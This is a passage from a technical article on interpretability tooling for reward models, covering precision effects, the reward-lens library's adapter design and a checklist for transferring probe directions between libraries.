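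The contributions in an attribution may therefore not quite add up to the score. Converting h to 32 bits before taking the dot product avoids further rounding in the sum, but doesn't recover the precision already lost in the model. A probe with a large weight on one of the big entries will be especially sensitive to the format. Its threshold may also need adjusting if the probe was fitted in one format and is used in the other.

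Rounding can have larger effects in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many alternative MLPs. A tiny difference can change which MLPs are selected, and the hidden state may then change a lot. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in half precision, the logits of its version of Mixtral, one such model, differed from the original's, and the absolute errors had a standard deviation of about 0.002. It suggests skipping folding and centring to reduce the error, since both change the numbers being rounded. An error of 0.002 hardly matters for most readings, but it could matter for attribution or patching when the effect itself is only a few thousandths.

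### Why reward-lens has its own hooks

Nadaf built reward-lens on plain PyTorch hooks and Hugging Face models instead of TransformerLens because, he says, TransformerLens's high-level functions all assume an unembedding that produces scores for a vocabulary, whereas a reward model ends in a reward head. Using Hugging Face's standard text-classification class, reward-lens can load many reward models without changing their weights, but Nadaf had to reimplement the code for hooks and caches.

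The objection applies to some functions, such as those for attribution to tokens, but not to the hooks. The cache returns a hidden state regardless of what follows the last layer, and the researcher can supply the reward head as w. The objection is also weaker since TransformerLens 3, because the bridge accepts a Hugging Face model that the researcher has already loaded, as well as some classes that don't predict the next token. nnsight doesn't require a vocabulary output, since it can trace any PyTorch model. The more lasting advantage of reward-lens is that it handles the differences between reward models.

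Besides layer names, the models differ in their reward heads and in what their modules return. The head may be called `score` or `classifier`, or it may consist of several matrices behind a gate. The modules may return a single array of numbers, a tuple or an object with named fields. reward-lens handles these differences with adapters. Every adapter has the same ten methods for finding the reward head, going through the layers, locating the attention and MLP parts, and extracting the numbers from the model's output. The lens, attribution and patching code uses only these methods, so it doesn't have to change for a new model.

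The library has adapters for Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2 and ArmoRM, and a generic adapter that searches the model for its layers and head. The generic adapter might pick the wrong module, so it is worth checking on a few texts that applying the head it found to the normalised last state reproduces the model's reward.

For ArmoRM, the adapter's default direction is the mean of the nineteen rows. The `per_objective_directions` method returns the rows separately, and a researcher needs these to calculate the direction w(x) that ArmoRM actually uses for a prompt.

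Nadaf describes the final normalisation as absorbed into w, but takes w from the head's weights and leaves the normalisation in the model. The model's reward depends on g ⊙ w, where g is the normalisation's gain, while the Reward Lens reads unnormalised states along w. If the entries of g differ, omitting g changes the direction of the reading as well as its scale. Multiplying w by g once, when loading the model, would correct the direction.

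reward-lens returns attribution and patching results as different types, `ComponentResult` and `PatchingResult`. Nadaf wanted to make it harder for researchers to report a contribution as though it were a cause. Both types list the components in the same format, so one line of code can plot them side by side. The separate types are a sensible precaution, but the shared format can suggest that the numbers are more comparable than they are. By default, the library stores activations only at the final token, which is all that attribution needs. Patching needs the option `cache_full_sequences`, because it replaces a component's activations across the text.

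### Moving a direction between libraries

A researcher who fits a direction in one library and uses it in another can catch most of these problems with a few checks on a handful of texts of different lengths.

1. Print the tokens in both libraries. They should match, including any start, end and padding tokens.
2. Print the shape of the hidden states and compare the states themselves at the same layer and position. If they match those of a neighbouring layer instead, the layer number is off by one.
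3. Calculate the average entry of a hidden state in each library. If it is zero in only one of them, that library has centred the stream, and w needs correcting or refitting.
4. If w comes from the model's weights, apply it to the normalised last state and compare the result with the model's output. For a single token, use the difference from another token, since centring the unembedding shifts all the logits together.
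5. Move any preprocessing along with w. If the probe subtracted a mean μ from each state and divided the entries by their standard deviations σ, the direction for unprocessed states is w/σ, dividing entry by entry, and the constant is b − (w/σ)·μ.
6. Compare the scores for all the texts, first one at a time and then in a batch. Matching verdicts aren't enough, because an error can move every score without pushing any of them across the threshold.
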